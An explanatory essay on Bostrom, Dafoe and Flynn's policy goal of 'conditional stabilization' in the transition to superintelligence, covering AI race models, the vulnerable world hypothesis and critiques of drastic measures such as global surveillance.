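# Conditional stabilization in the transition to superintelligence

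## What conditional stabilization means

Conditional stabilization is a policy goal for the period in which people develop superintelligence, meaning general artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds human cognitive ability. Roughly, the goal is that if the world is heading for catastrophe because its states, companies and citizens cannot coordinate, and only drastic measures would prevent it, somebody takes those measures in time. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) lists it as one of twelve "desiderata", or things worth wanting, for the governance of advanced AI. All three worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. They released the paper in 2016 as *Policy Desiderata in the Development of Machine Superintelligence*, revised it substantially in 2018, and published it in 2020 in S. Matthew Liao's collection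 *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*.

### Superintelligence, coordination failure and decisive advantage

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) distinguishes superintelligence from artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI would do most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent people, and superintelligence would go well beyond that. The step from one to the other could be short, because AI systems that help with AI research produce better systems, which help more. Researchers call this runaway cycle an "intelligence explosion", and Rendall and colleagues think its early stages may already show in the work that coding agents do for AI developers. Sceptics answer that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production. The effect on invention matters most for conditional stabilization, because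 a world that invents much faster also reaches dangerous inventions faster and has less time to agree on what to do about them.

Bostrom and colleagues assume all of this and ask what would follow, without arguing that it will happen. Symons (2025), in *Social and Political Aspects of the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, thinks parts of their analysis arguably depend on unrealistic predictions that superintelligence will arrive soon, and suggests reading the scenario as a "philosophical fable", useful in the way the state of nature was useful to early modern political thought. The objection about timing is open to dispute. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 2,778 experts gave even odds of AI outperforming people at nearly all tasks by 2047, and report that many now expect AGI within a decade. Symons makes a stronger point that existential risk and the pace of social and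 cultural change would remain problems even if superintelligence never came.

A global coordination failure is an outcome that is bad for nearly everyone and happens because actors cannot make or enforce an agreement to avoid it. Suppose two developers could each spend a year testing the controls on a new system. Each would prefer that both wait rather than both rush. But a developer who waits alone gives up the lead, and neither can check what the other is doing, so both rush and run a risk that neither would have chosen. Bostrom and colleagues expect such a race to cut investment in safety research and make developers less willing to accept delays or use control methods that slow a system down. A similar race may be starting. Rendall and colleagues recount that in 2024 a US congressional commission on China recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI, but they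 add that China does not yet seem determined to race to superintelligence.

A race is only one route to failure. Superintelligence might lead to the discovery of a weapon so cheap that almost anyone could build it. Or competition might push countries to give up protections they would all prefer to keep, such as rules against mistreating digital minds, if those minds matter morally.

The last basic term, decisive strategic advantage, means a lead large enough for one actor to impose its will on all others. Whether a lead is large enough depends on the competition. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage*, a short reference entry, points out that a technology sufficient to dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be today. Analysts disagree about whether superintelligence would confer such an advantage. Some worry that it could find an adversary's submarines and mobile missile launchers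 and so cancel out the adversary's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could defeat such attempts, and others think that espionage would soon erase any lead.

Bostrom and colleagues suggest, when discussing coordination, that the world might prefer paths of development that give some actor a decisive advantage, to be used "if necessary, to stabilize the world". They also warn, when discussing the distribution of power, that the same advantage could let whoever gains it first determine the entire future. Much of the argument over conditional stabilization is about this problem, that the advantage could be a remedy or a danger depending on who holds it.

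The link between stabilization and a lead dates from the early days of the idea. In a 2017 set of slides, *Interactions between the AI Control Problem and the Governance Problem*, Bostrom observed that openness in research narrows the gap between the leading developer and its nearest follower, perhaps from a couple of years to a few months, and in the limiting case to nothing. A narrower gap helps stop a small group from monopolizing the benefits. But Bostrom said it could be fatal if safety takes significant extra work once the AI is complete, if running a system safely makes it perform worse at first, or if later technology lets any small group destroy the world. Bostrom advised openness for now, with conditional stabilization as a "desired property" and preparations for the leading groups to pool their research later.

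### The parts of the definition

More precisely, the published goal is for "the development trajectory and the wider political context" to be such that, if catastrophic coordination failure would follow without drastic stabilizing measures, "the requisite stabilization is undertaken in time to avert catastrophe."

The condition is met only if a failure of global coordination threatens to cause a catastrophe and drastic measures are necessary to prevent it. If one cautious developer with no rivals builds a system that behaves in ways nobody intended, that is a failure of AI safety, which Bostrom and colleagues treat as a separate goal. If an ordinary treaty or a licensing scheme would prevent the catastrophe, the condition is not met, however grave the danger.

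The action is whatever the danger requires. Bostrom and colleagues mention central control of the dangerous technology, or monitoring good enough to detect and intercept any attempt to use it destructively. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers the possibility that technology will eventually devastate any civilization without far stronger policing and global governance. He writes that the changes needed to stabilize the world depend on the particular vulnerability.

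Action must also come in time to avert the catastrophe. Bostrom points out that the last useful moment to act could come soon after the danger becomes clear to everyone, or even before, so a prompt response to a recognized danger could still be too late.

The examples are three. Some actor or actors might need a feasible option to do one of the following:

- establish a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the major features of its domain;
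- run a regime of intensive global surveillance;
- strictly suppress the spread of dangerous technology or scientific knowledge.

Bostrom and colleagues introduce these with "might mean" and join them with "or". They do not ask for all three or say who should hold the option.

Let C stand for "coordination failure will bring catastrophe unless someone takes drastic measures" and S for "someone takes sufficient measures in time". The goal is then C → S, which is violated only if C is true and S is false. A world can therefore meet the goal without ever doing anything drastic, by keeping C false. Better treaties and stronger habits of cooperation help to do this, and Bostrom and colleagues recommend work on both. But if rulers impose a worldwide surveillance regime on a false alarm, C is also false, and the goal, read literally, is still met. The goal rules out acting too late but not taking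 drastic measures without need, so protection against that has to come from somewhere else.

### The "vector field" method

The goal is stated abstractly because of the method behind it. Bostrom and colleagues ask in which direction the special circumstances of superintelligence should move people who start from many different political views, rather than defending one ideal policy or moral theory. In mathematics, a vector field attaches an arrow to every point in a space. Here each point is a political position, and the arrow shows how the new circumstances should shift someone who holds it.

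Their example is economic equality. Let X be the emphasis a person thinks states should give to equality today, and Y the special circumstances superintelligence would bring. In those circumstances, the person should give equality the emphasis f<sub>Y</sub>(X). The function f might add something to X, in which case an egalitarian and a libertarian would both move the same way and still disagree. Or it might change the question, because some kinds of inequality would cease to matter and others would become more important. If f had a separate, unrelated answer for every ideology, it would be "nothing more than a lookup table", and the method would offer nothing general.

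*(notes on) Policy Desiderata for Superintelligent AI*, a reader's summary posted online, explains this as the view that facts matter separately from values. A commenter there replied that the method needs a stronger condition, that facts matter to people in a shared way. Someone who thinks about politics in terms of material consumption and someone who thinks in terms of dignity and relationships may draw only loosely related lessons from the same event.

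Conditional stabilization seems to suit the method well, since people of almost any political view want to avoid the end of civilization. A person wary of central power and a supporter of world government can both agree that an emergency capacity to prevent catastrophic coordination failure becomes more valuable as such failure becomes more likely. But Bostrom and colleagues note elsewhere in the paper that automated security and surveillance could help a regime survive without support from elites or the public, which gives the person wary of central power a reason to want less emergency capacity in the same circumstances. The method identifies both considerations but not their net effect, which depends on the weights each person started with.

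Bostrom and colleagues also limit what counts as a desideratum. If the arrival of superintelligence gave A more reason to harm B, and B more reason to harm A, one could describe the pattern as a general recommendation to attack each other more, but they exclude such cases because nobody would want everyone to follow it. This limit fits a little awkwardly with the option of decisive strategic advantage, which each great power might welcome for itself and dread for a rival. The phrase "some actor or actors" avoids the difficulty by leaving the holder unnamed, and it is doubtful that the agreement would last if the holder were named.

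### Its place among the other goals

The twelve desiderata fall under four headings: efficiency, allocation, population and process. Conditional stabilization, which may involve world government and mass surveillance, comes under efficiency. Efficiency here means protecting or enlarging the total available to everyone. A catastrophe that leaves nearly everybody worse off is the extreme case of waste, so preventing one counts as an efficiency gain however the total is divided.

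That question falls under allocation, where conditional stabilization conflicts most directly with continuity, the aim of keeping order while preventing unnecessarily large shifts in who holds wealth and power. The extreme case Bostrom and colleagues describe is a single nation, organization or individual owning and controlling everything. A singleton need not take that form, but one imposed by a single superpower could come close. The word "unnecessarily" allows for concentration that is needed to prevent disaster. It also means that continuity can provide the missing protection against false alarms, since seizing power in response to a danger that did not exist would be unnecessary by definition.

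Stabilization is also in tension with expeditious progress, the goal of eventually developing safe superintelligence and getting its benefits early. Suppressing research most obviously threatens the early benefits. Bostrom and colleagues take this seriously because superintelligence might bring medicine that stops aging, so for people who care about their own survival, a delay of some decades could determine whether they live or die. The effect on eventual development is less clear, since a catastrophe would end progress altogether and stabilization that prevented one would serve this part of the goal.

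Several other goals that Bostrom and colleagues list support conditional stabilization. "Speed and decisiveness" calls for a political setting in which decisions can be made and implemented worldwide much faster than through ordinary treaties. Without that, the deadline in conditional stabilization might be impossible to meet. Alternatively, the capacity to slow developments down until ordinary negotiation can keep up would make drastic measures less likely to be needed. Adaptability, the capacity to revise laws and norms to fit new circumstances, including those on the role of consent, would make emergency arrangements easier to set up. Wisdom and technical understanding affect whether those in charge can tell a real emergency from a false one.

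### Four claims to keep apart

Four claims about conditional stabilization are easily confused: that the condition may arise, that an option for drastic measures should exist, that someone should use the option if the condition arises, and that the measures are desirable now. People can accept some of these and reject others, and accepting the definition commits them to fewer of the claims than its list of examples might suggest.

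Conditional stabilization commits its holder to act if the condition arises, but the commitment is limited. Bostrom and colleagues offer their desiderata as considerations that deserve extra weight, and other considerations could outweigh them. Someone could hold the goal and still reject a particular measure as worse than the catastrophe it would prevent.

The goal leaves open the factual question of whether the condition may arise. A person who is sure that the world will always coordinate well enough can endorse conditional stabilization without giving anything up. Bostrom and colleagues say only that catastrophic coordination failures seem "comparatively plausible" around superintelligence. In his 2019 paper, Bostrom likewise treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, though he calls it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

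The case for having an option also depends on the premises that the condition has a real chance of arising and that nobody could assemble the measures from scratch before the deadline. Proposals for a pause in AI development have a similar structure. For instance, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" and discusses which thresholds could trigger it, so people can debate the pause mechanism and its trigger separately.

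Conditional stabilization requires governments to have the option to stabilize and to use it if necessary. Suppose researchers working with an advanced AI discover a device that could kill most of humanity and that a few people could build in a garage for the price of a used car. Suppose too that governments agreed years earlier on emergency powers to monitor laboratories and workshops everywhere, and trained the inspectors, but never switched the system on. If the device needs a rare component that only two factories make, governments can guard the factories, so the condition for using the powers is not met and they stay unused. If every part is on sale in any hardware shop and the design is already online, guarding factories will not help, and the goal requires governments to switch the system on before anyone finishes building the device. If they argue for a month while somebody builds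 it, the goal has failed, even though they had the option the whole time.

The online summary paraphrases conditional stabilization as an ability to take drastic measures "should we need to use this ability". This leaves out the last case, where having the ability is not enough.

The definition does not imply that the measures are desirable now, and Bostrom does not claim that they are in the 2019 paper. He finds only a "pro tanto reason" for stronger surveillance and global governance, meaning a reason that counts in their favor but that others may outweigh. A supporter of conditional stabilization can also agree with the online summary, which describes global surveillance as terrible on the face of it and raises the question of whether moving straight to it is premature.

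Still, a supporter may have to accept more of the machinery of stabilization today than they would like, depending on how long it takes to build and how much warning the world can expect. Bostrom estimates that a reliable system of universal monitoring would take many years to build, while the warning before a catastrophe could in a bad case be hours or days. In that case, governments would have to build the system before they knew whether they needed it. Bostrom suggests developing such capabilities in advance without using them to anything like their full extent, but concedes that a system on standby carries some of the dangers of one in use, because someone may later use it for oppression.

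## Which coordination failures could require drastic measures

How much emergency machinery is worth building depends partly on how likely the condition is to arise and what kind of failure would cause it. Bostrom and colleagues name three candidates: a doomsday weapon that almost anyone could build, a race that cuts safety, and a "race to the bottom" in other protections.

Countries could race to the bottom in how they treat digital minds. Suppose AI systems whose interests matter morally do much of the world's work, and one country bans mistreating them. Employers there face costs that employers elsewhere avoid, so work moves abroad and the country loses income and influence. Each government might therefore drop such a ban, even if all of them would prefer a world in which everyone kept it. Bostrom and colleagues also mention evolutionary dynamics. If organizations that spend only on growth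 spread fastest, they could crowd out all the others, and nobody could stop them without global coordination.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In his 2019 paper, Bostrom puts such dangers into a more general framework. He compares invention to pulling balls out of an urn, with no way to put them back. Most have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed or moderately harmful), but the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it.

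The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. Stated exactly, it holds that if people keep developing technology, they will sooner or later gain capabilities that make it "extremely likely" that civilization is devastated, unless the world has moved far enough out of what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features:

- Limited preventive policing. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99 percent of the population strongly oppose.
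- Limited global governance. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, particularly where vital national security interests are at stake.
- Diverse motivations. Many people and states act largely out of self-interest, and a few actors, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

Devastation means any destructive event at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population (1.2 billion of today's eight billion people), or a fall in world GDP of more than 50 percent that lasts for more than a decade. Bostrom sets the threshold below extinction because he wants to know when the harm of staying in the default condition would outweigh reasonable objections to leaving it.

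### Four types of vulnerability

In Bostrom's best-known thought experiment, "easy nukes", a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery are enough to make a nuclear bomb. In reality, a bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to produce. But the physicist Leo Szilard didn't know that when he thought of the nuclear chain reaction in September 1933. If bombs had been easy to make, Szilard could have asked other physicists to stop publishing, but persuading them would have meant explaining why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the dismissed physicists would have tried to guess the reason. After the first few cities were destroyed, governments might have confiscated glass and batteries and raided homes to find them. In Bostrom's optimistic version, people abandon the cities and live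 under strict surveillance without electricity or glass. In the pessimistic version, they fight civil wars with nuclear weapons until nobody is able to assemble another bomb.

"Easy nukes" is a Type-1 vulnerability, in which a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. A more destructive technology can be harder to use and still qualify. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to make one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If they could instead make a pathogen in that year that kills billions from a single release, Bostrom thinks civilization would probably fall within a few years.

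Deterrence fails here because it works only on people who would rather avoid the penalty. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would not be deterred by any penalty. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. If each of them destroyed a city, catching every one afterwards would not save civilization. States would have to stop them beforehand, so Type 1 exposes the gap in preventive policing. It can also expose the gap in global governance, since somebody could make the pathogen in a single country that refuses to monitor its residents. A crime by one person can therefore count as a coordination failure, because nearly every government would want all governments to police the danger, but some might not do it.

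In a Type-2a vulnerability, powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and have incentives to do so. Bostrom's example is "safe first strike". During the Cold War, both superpowers hid missiles in submarines, so neither could attack first and expect to escape retaliation. If submarines had been easy to track and missile launches hard to detect, whoever struck first would have come through more or less unharmed, or would have believed so. Even a government with no apocalyptic motive might then have attacked out of fear that the other side was about to. The gap is in global governance. Better domestic policing would not help much, and Bostrom notes that states with more control over their own populations have fought the bloodiest wars.

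A Type-2b vulnerability involves many actors, each of whom gains by doing slight damage that adds up to devastation. In Bostrom's example, "worse global warming," the climate is several times more sensitive than it really is, and the planet warms by 15 or 20°C instead of 3. He also imagines an action that saves anyone who takes it some fraction of their yearly income but causes civilization to collapse if half the world takes it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1 percent would be enough to tempt half the world. Governments can usually punish polluters after the fact, so the main gap is again in global governance, where some states will leave the costly cuts to others.

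Competition over digital labor has much the same structure, but Bostrom's threshold could fail to capture the harm, because an economy might boom while its digital workers suffered. Conditional stabilization has no numerical threshold, so it could cover such a catastrophe.

The remaining category, Type 0, covers technologies with a hidden risk that leads civilization to destroy itself by accident. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment sets off a process that converts the Earth into strange matter. Bostrom stipulates that Type-0 disasters result from bad luck rather than coordination failure, because even well-coordinated actors would have gone ahead, believing that the benefits outweighed the risks. More caution might help, but neither governance gap is the cause, so conditional stabilization does not apply.

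The line between an accident and a coordination failure is not always clear. In 1954 American scientists expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would not contribute. If an equally simple mistake had hidden a danger that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, that would have been an accident. If the scientists had instead known of a 1 percent chance and tested the bomb anyway, for fear that Germany would build one first, Bostrom counts this as Type 2a, with harm that is possible but not certain. A race to superintelligence would be the same kind of case if the developers knew the danger and went ahead because of their rivals.

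### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, calculated how much safety competitors in such a race would give up. In their model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

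A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team does not care who wins, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. μ measures how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, taking risks is the main way to get ahead.

When two teams know nobody's capability, not even their own, each has an even chance of winning. If one team lowers its safety, s, by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth se, so the expected gain is εse/μ. But half the time the team would have won anyway, and then lowering safety only makes a disaster more likely, which reduces its expected payoff by ε/2. In equilibrium, where neither team can do better by changing its own choice, the gain equals the reduction, so s = μ/(2e).

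With μ and e both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50 percent, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25. If both had chosen total safety, each would still have had an even chance of winning, and its expected payoff would have been 0.5. Both teams lose half of that payoff because neither can rely on the other to be careful.

If both teams know both capabilities, the more capable team wins, but its lead, Δ, limits how careful it can be. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the other team would have to lower its own safety level to s − Δ, and its expected payoff would be s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is (1 − e)s. It therefore holds back only if s is no more than Δ/e. When e is 1 and the lead is 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, and the chance of disaster is 70 percent. With e still at 1, the average chance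 of disaster over all possible leads is 67 percent.

The general formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give the following chances of disaster when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows every capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

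More enmity makes the race more dangerous, and so do more teams, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own. If μ is 4 and enmity is 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent. Only low-capability teams take risks in that situation, and a low-capability team is less likely to win when there are more teams. A later model supports the general tendency. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) cites a finding by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

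More surprisingly, teams are safest when they do not know where they stand in the race, because they cannot tell when cutting corners would benefit them.

### Which assumptions carry the result

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a state with a small lead is only somewhat more likely to win. States that learn each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. Unless a small lead greatly improves the odds of winning, the reduction in competition is the stronger effect, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer than private knowledge. The warning about information therefore applies mainly to races that are very close and in which small leads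 are very decisive.

Armstrong and colleagues also have each team choose once, without seeing what the others do. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed continuously as each watches the other, while safety research advances at a steady pace. A disaster can happen only when the leading system is ahead of safety. Suppose that both firms' profits would grow by 10 percent a year if they raced, and that safety advances at half of the firms' top speed. Keeping pace with safety then lowers their annual profit growth by 5 percentage points, so two tied firms do better by keeping pace if racing carries an effective risk of disaster above 5 percent a year.

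Firms may still race. Fudenberg and Koh find that only racing is stable when the risk is low and only pacing is stable when it is high. In between, both are stable, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects of the other. Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain, because a firm that starts racing can build a larger lead before its rival responds if it can hide its new capabilities for a while.

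The most important assumption is probably how bad it would be to lose control of superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that either pause or race, where racing carries a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and allows the harm from losing control to exceed the value of winning. If that harm is great enough, both states pause out of self-interest. If it is small and neither state is far ahead, both race. In some cases in between, both would prefer a joint pause but each fears that the other will cheat. In others, the leader pauses while the laggard tries to catch up.

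The 2013 model already allows for some of this. It considers only the relative distances between winning, losing and disaster, so e is small whenever disaster would be far worse than losing, however much the teams dislike each other. With two teams, μ at 1 and all capabilities known, reducing e from 1 to 0.1 cuts the risk from 67 percent to about 10 percent. The high risk figures come from assuming that competitors think losing is nearly as bad as disaster. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that states should see losing this way, arguing that the rewards of racing may be smaller than they look and that racing makes an opponent more likely to race.

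In practice, the competitors' beliefs matter, and many people inside the AI industry now believe that the danger is serious and that they cannot slow down alone. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement asking the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if necessary (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes executives and researchers who want governments, rivals or outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. In Roussel and colleagues' terms, that sounds more like a problem of trust than a race that nobody wants to leave. If so, credible assurances might be enough to achieve conditional stabilization without drastic measures.

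People in a race may not respond to danger as the models assume. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), 338 participants played a race in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately but raised their own risk of a setback at the end. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 percent as when it was 90. They were more likely to choose it after their opponent had just done so. Falling behind also seems to have made them more reckless, though this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest analyses. Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned these analyses in advance, and the risk in their game fell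 only on the player who took it, whereas an AI disaster would hit everyone. Still, if real developers behave this way, evidence of greater danger may slow them less than the models predict.

### Is the world vulnerable?

The race is a danger that people can already see. The vulnerable world hypothesis is broader, and one can break it into four premises:

1. There is some technology within reach that would let a few people devastate civilization, or would give states or large populations strong reasons to do things that devastate it.
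2. People will keep inventing until they find it.
3. When they do, enough people will want to use it destructively, or will follow the incentives.
4. Policing and international institutions like today's will not stop them.

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023), the physicist Michael Nielsen examines whether such a technology exists. The opposite view, which he calls the Friendly World Hypothesis, is that it is extremely unlikely that any capability will make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even in the semi-anarchic default condition. He thinks most people in science and technology take this view for granted.

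Nielsen points out that at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, the energy of a one-kiloton explosion would cost about $50,000 as electricity. The difficulty of making the materials, rather than the price of the energy, protects the world from cheap nuclear weapons. He also imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium under a thin inert coating. Its inhabitants might never have seen a fire, and would think the idea absurd until they learned enough chemistry to start one that burned everything. Nielsen has not done the detailed calculations for this planet. The example shows how a civilization could be vulnerable without suspecting it, but not how likely that is on Earth.

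Nielsen argues that our survival so far offers little reassurance that mass destruction is hard to cause. Chance has produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, and someone who understands the physics can search for the dangerous ones directly.

He also raises two difficulties for the hypothesis. Nobody can test it in the usual way, because it concerns all possible future technologies. Even building a cheap doomsday device would not show that disaster had been nearly inevitable. A technology's danger also depends on everything around it. Fire is a smaller threat in a city with fire engines and building codes, so it may be a mistake to look for black balls one at a time.

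The economist Robin Hanson objects that the available evidence points the other way. In *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a blog post on an early version of Bostrom's paper, he writes that many people in technology think small groups can do more and more damage with guns, germs, hacking and so on, but that he has yet to see a data series showing it. He quotes Bostrom's colleague Anders Sandberg, who in 2018 compared weapons by lethality per dollar and found the AK-47 and nuclear weapons about equal. Sandberg noted that the heavier weapons need large support teams, and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

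This is good evidence against a steady slide toward "easy nukes", but weaker evidence against the hypothesis, which requires only one bad discovery. In Bostrom's thought experiment, a graph of the damage individuals could do would have looked reassuring right up to 1933. Sandberg's point about support teams would also no longer hold if AI could do a team's work.

The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, disputes the premise that people will keep inventing until they find a black ball. He thinks the urn is a poor model because technologies build on one another, like the branches of the "tech tree" in a strategy game, rather than turning up at random. Researchers could therefore map the tree, find the dangerous branches and avoid them. The map need not be complete, he argues, just as a mechanic who understands how a car's parts work together can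 find a fault without knowing every detail.

Bostrom had already qualified the metaphor, suggesting that balls might have textures that give clues to their color, or elastic bands that pull other balls out with them. The exact statement of the hypothesis also does not mention random draws. But the objection is still relevant to the premise, because if people could foresee black balls and agree to avoid them, development might continue without ever reaching one.

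A map would probably not be enough. Mechanics understand cars because people have built and broken millions of them, but nobody has explored the branches that matter here. A detailed map would also show the apocalyptic residual where to look. Nielsen recalls that the bomb designer Ted Taylor refused to describe one way to make a crude nuclear weapon because it was so simple. Most importantly, knowing about a danger does not make competitors avoid it. Companies are building toward superintelligence even though its dangers are already widely known.

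Ćirković also argues that the number of people who want to destroy civilization can change, and proposes that totalitarianism radicalizes many of them. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade Earth. If he is right, surveillance that drifts toward totalitarianism could create more of the people it is supposed to catch. This mechanism is plausible and is a problem for any plan that relies on policing, though a novel is not evidence of how often it happens.

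Ćirković would therefore try to shrink the residual through deradicalization. Bostrom estimates that for Type-1 dangers, halving the residual might cut the risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because nobody knows how many people it would take to devastate civilization. Suppose the residual contains 10,000 people, and the number needed is equally likely to be in the ones, tens, hundreds or thousands. Halving the residual then prevents devastation only if the number needed is above 5,000, which has about a 7.5 percent chance.

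Bostrom cites the Cold War as evidence on whether institutions like today's would cope. Both sides accepted that nuclear war was a real threat. Getting rid of most of the weapons would have reduced that threat and saved a great deal of money, yet decades of effort brought only limited disarmament. More encouragingly, only nine states have nuclear weapons, partly because of treaties, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. This suggests that the existing order can contain a weapon that is hard to make, but it leaves open how that order would handle one that is easy to make. There may also be milder remedies than leaving the default condition, such as developing protective technologies before dangerous ones.

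Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but says that its support for more surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to its probability. Hanson is wary of this reasoning. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and he worries that policy built around extreme, unlikely scenarios will also go wrong, especially if people look for new benefits of stronger governance but not for new dangers. Bostrom's paper is open to this criticism, since he admits to saying almost nothing about the downsides.

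The hypothesis could also be true without the condition in conditional stabilization being met, and vice versa. The hypothesis sets no date, so it could be true even if the first black ball comes centuries after superintelligence arrives. A race with a one-in-three chance of killing most people would not make devastation "extremely likely", but it could still be a catastrophe that only drastic measures would prevent.

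## Whether milder measures would be enough

The condition in conditional stabilization is met only if drastic measures are necessary, so anyone who expects it to be met has to explain why milder measures would not work. Bostrom considers four ways to stabilize a vulnerable world: restrict technology, change people's motives, build extremely effective preventive policing, or build effective global governance. He sees only limited promise in the first two, which leaves policing and governance. Critics think he overlooks how much safer better defenses could make the world.

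### Developing protection first

Stopping all technological development would be drastic. Bostrom thinks it would mean ending nearly all invention everywhere, and that permanent stagnation would itself be an existential catastrophe. He prefers "differential technological development", a principle he proposed in 2002 of slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other risks.

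Developing protections first can help even if people will eventually invent everything that can be invented. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) discusses "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple instructions that would let a small group with ordinary education and resources do catastrophic damage. Such a recipe is less dangerous where protection already exists. A pathogen that would devastate one population may do little to another that is already immune, and long-range missiles are less dangerous if an effective missile shield comes first.

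Some choices about which research to discourage or speed up are easy. Bostrom advises against research on laser isotope separation because it could make it easier to enrich uranium for bombs, and slightly cheaper nuclear power would not make up for that danger. He would speed up work on monitoring disease outbreaks and detecting secret weapons programs. Other choices are harder because the same knowledge has good and bad uses. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate "the lions from the lambs".

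The two halves of the principle also require different amounts of cooperation. One country can develop better vaccines alone, and everyone may benefit. But if only one country stops developing a dangerous technology, others can carry on, so slowing it down may require the same coordination whose failure caused the problem.

The main limit of differential development is that it only gives defenders more time. If a defense would normally arrive five years after the weapon, researchers might have it ready in time by starting early. But an early start isn't enough if attack keeps the advantage even when both technologies are mature. Nielsen calls such cases "dominant" recipes for ruin. One example is a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he finds logically possible but implausible. He considers self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop a more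 serious possibility. The only protection against a dominant recipe may be to keep people from discovering or using it.

### Controlling laboratories and suppliers

Governments can sometimes protect a population by controlling a few places instead of watching everyone. For biological risks, Bostrom suggests background checks and monitoring for staff in some laboratories, licenses for amateur biologists, and limits on access to the most advanced instruments. Governments could have a small number of closely monitored companies make DNA to order instead of letting anyone buy a DNA synthesis machine.

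These controls work only if the danger depends on something scarce, so they would do nothing about "easy nukes", which need only common materials. They may also work only for a while. Bostrom expects that some dangerous technologies will at first require specialist skills and equipment, so that for several years only people in certain laboratories could use them. Screening those people could reduce the risk considerably until the technology becomes easier to use, by which time governments would need to have another measure ready.

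### Changing people's motives

Once a technology is easy to use, screening a few specialists is no longer enough, and one would have to change the motives of almost everyone who might use it destructively. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type-1 risk by only 5 or 10 percent, because he is uncertain how destructive the technology would be. He treats it as roughly equally likely that the technology would let an average person kill a million people, ten million, a hundred million, a billion, or everyone alive.

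The figure of 7.5 percent for a residual of 10,000 people is one case of a general formula. If the residual contains N people, and the number needed to devastate civilization is equally likely to fall in each order of magnitude up to N, the probability that it lies between N/2 and N, so that halving the residual helps, is

log 2 / log N.

Halving the residual lowers the risk by 10 percent if it contains 1,000 people and by 5 percent if it contains a million. Halving the risk takes a much larger reduction. A residual of 10,000 would have to shrink to 100, which means changing the minds of 99 percent of the people in it.

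The true benefit of halving the residual could be even smaller. If each member of a residual of 8,000 could kill a million people, 1,200 of them could devastate civilization by Bostrom's definition, and halving the residual would still leave 4,000. But the calculation measures only whether civilization is devastated. Halving the number of attackers might halve the number of cities destroyed, which would be well worth achieving even if civilization were still devastated.

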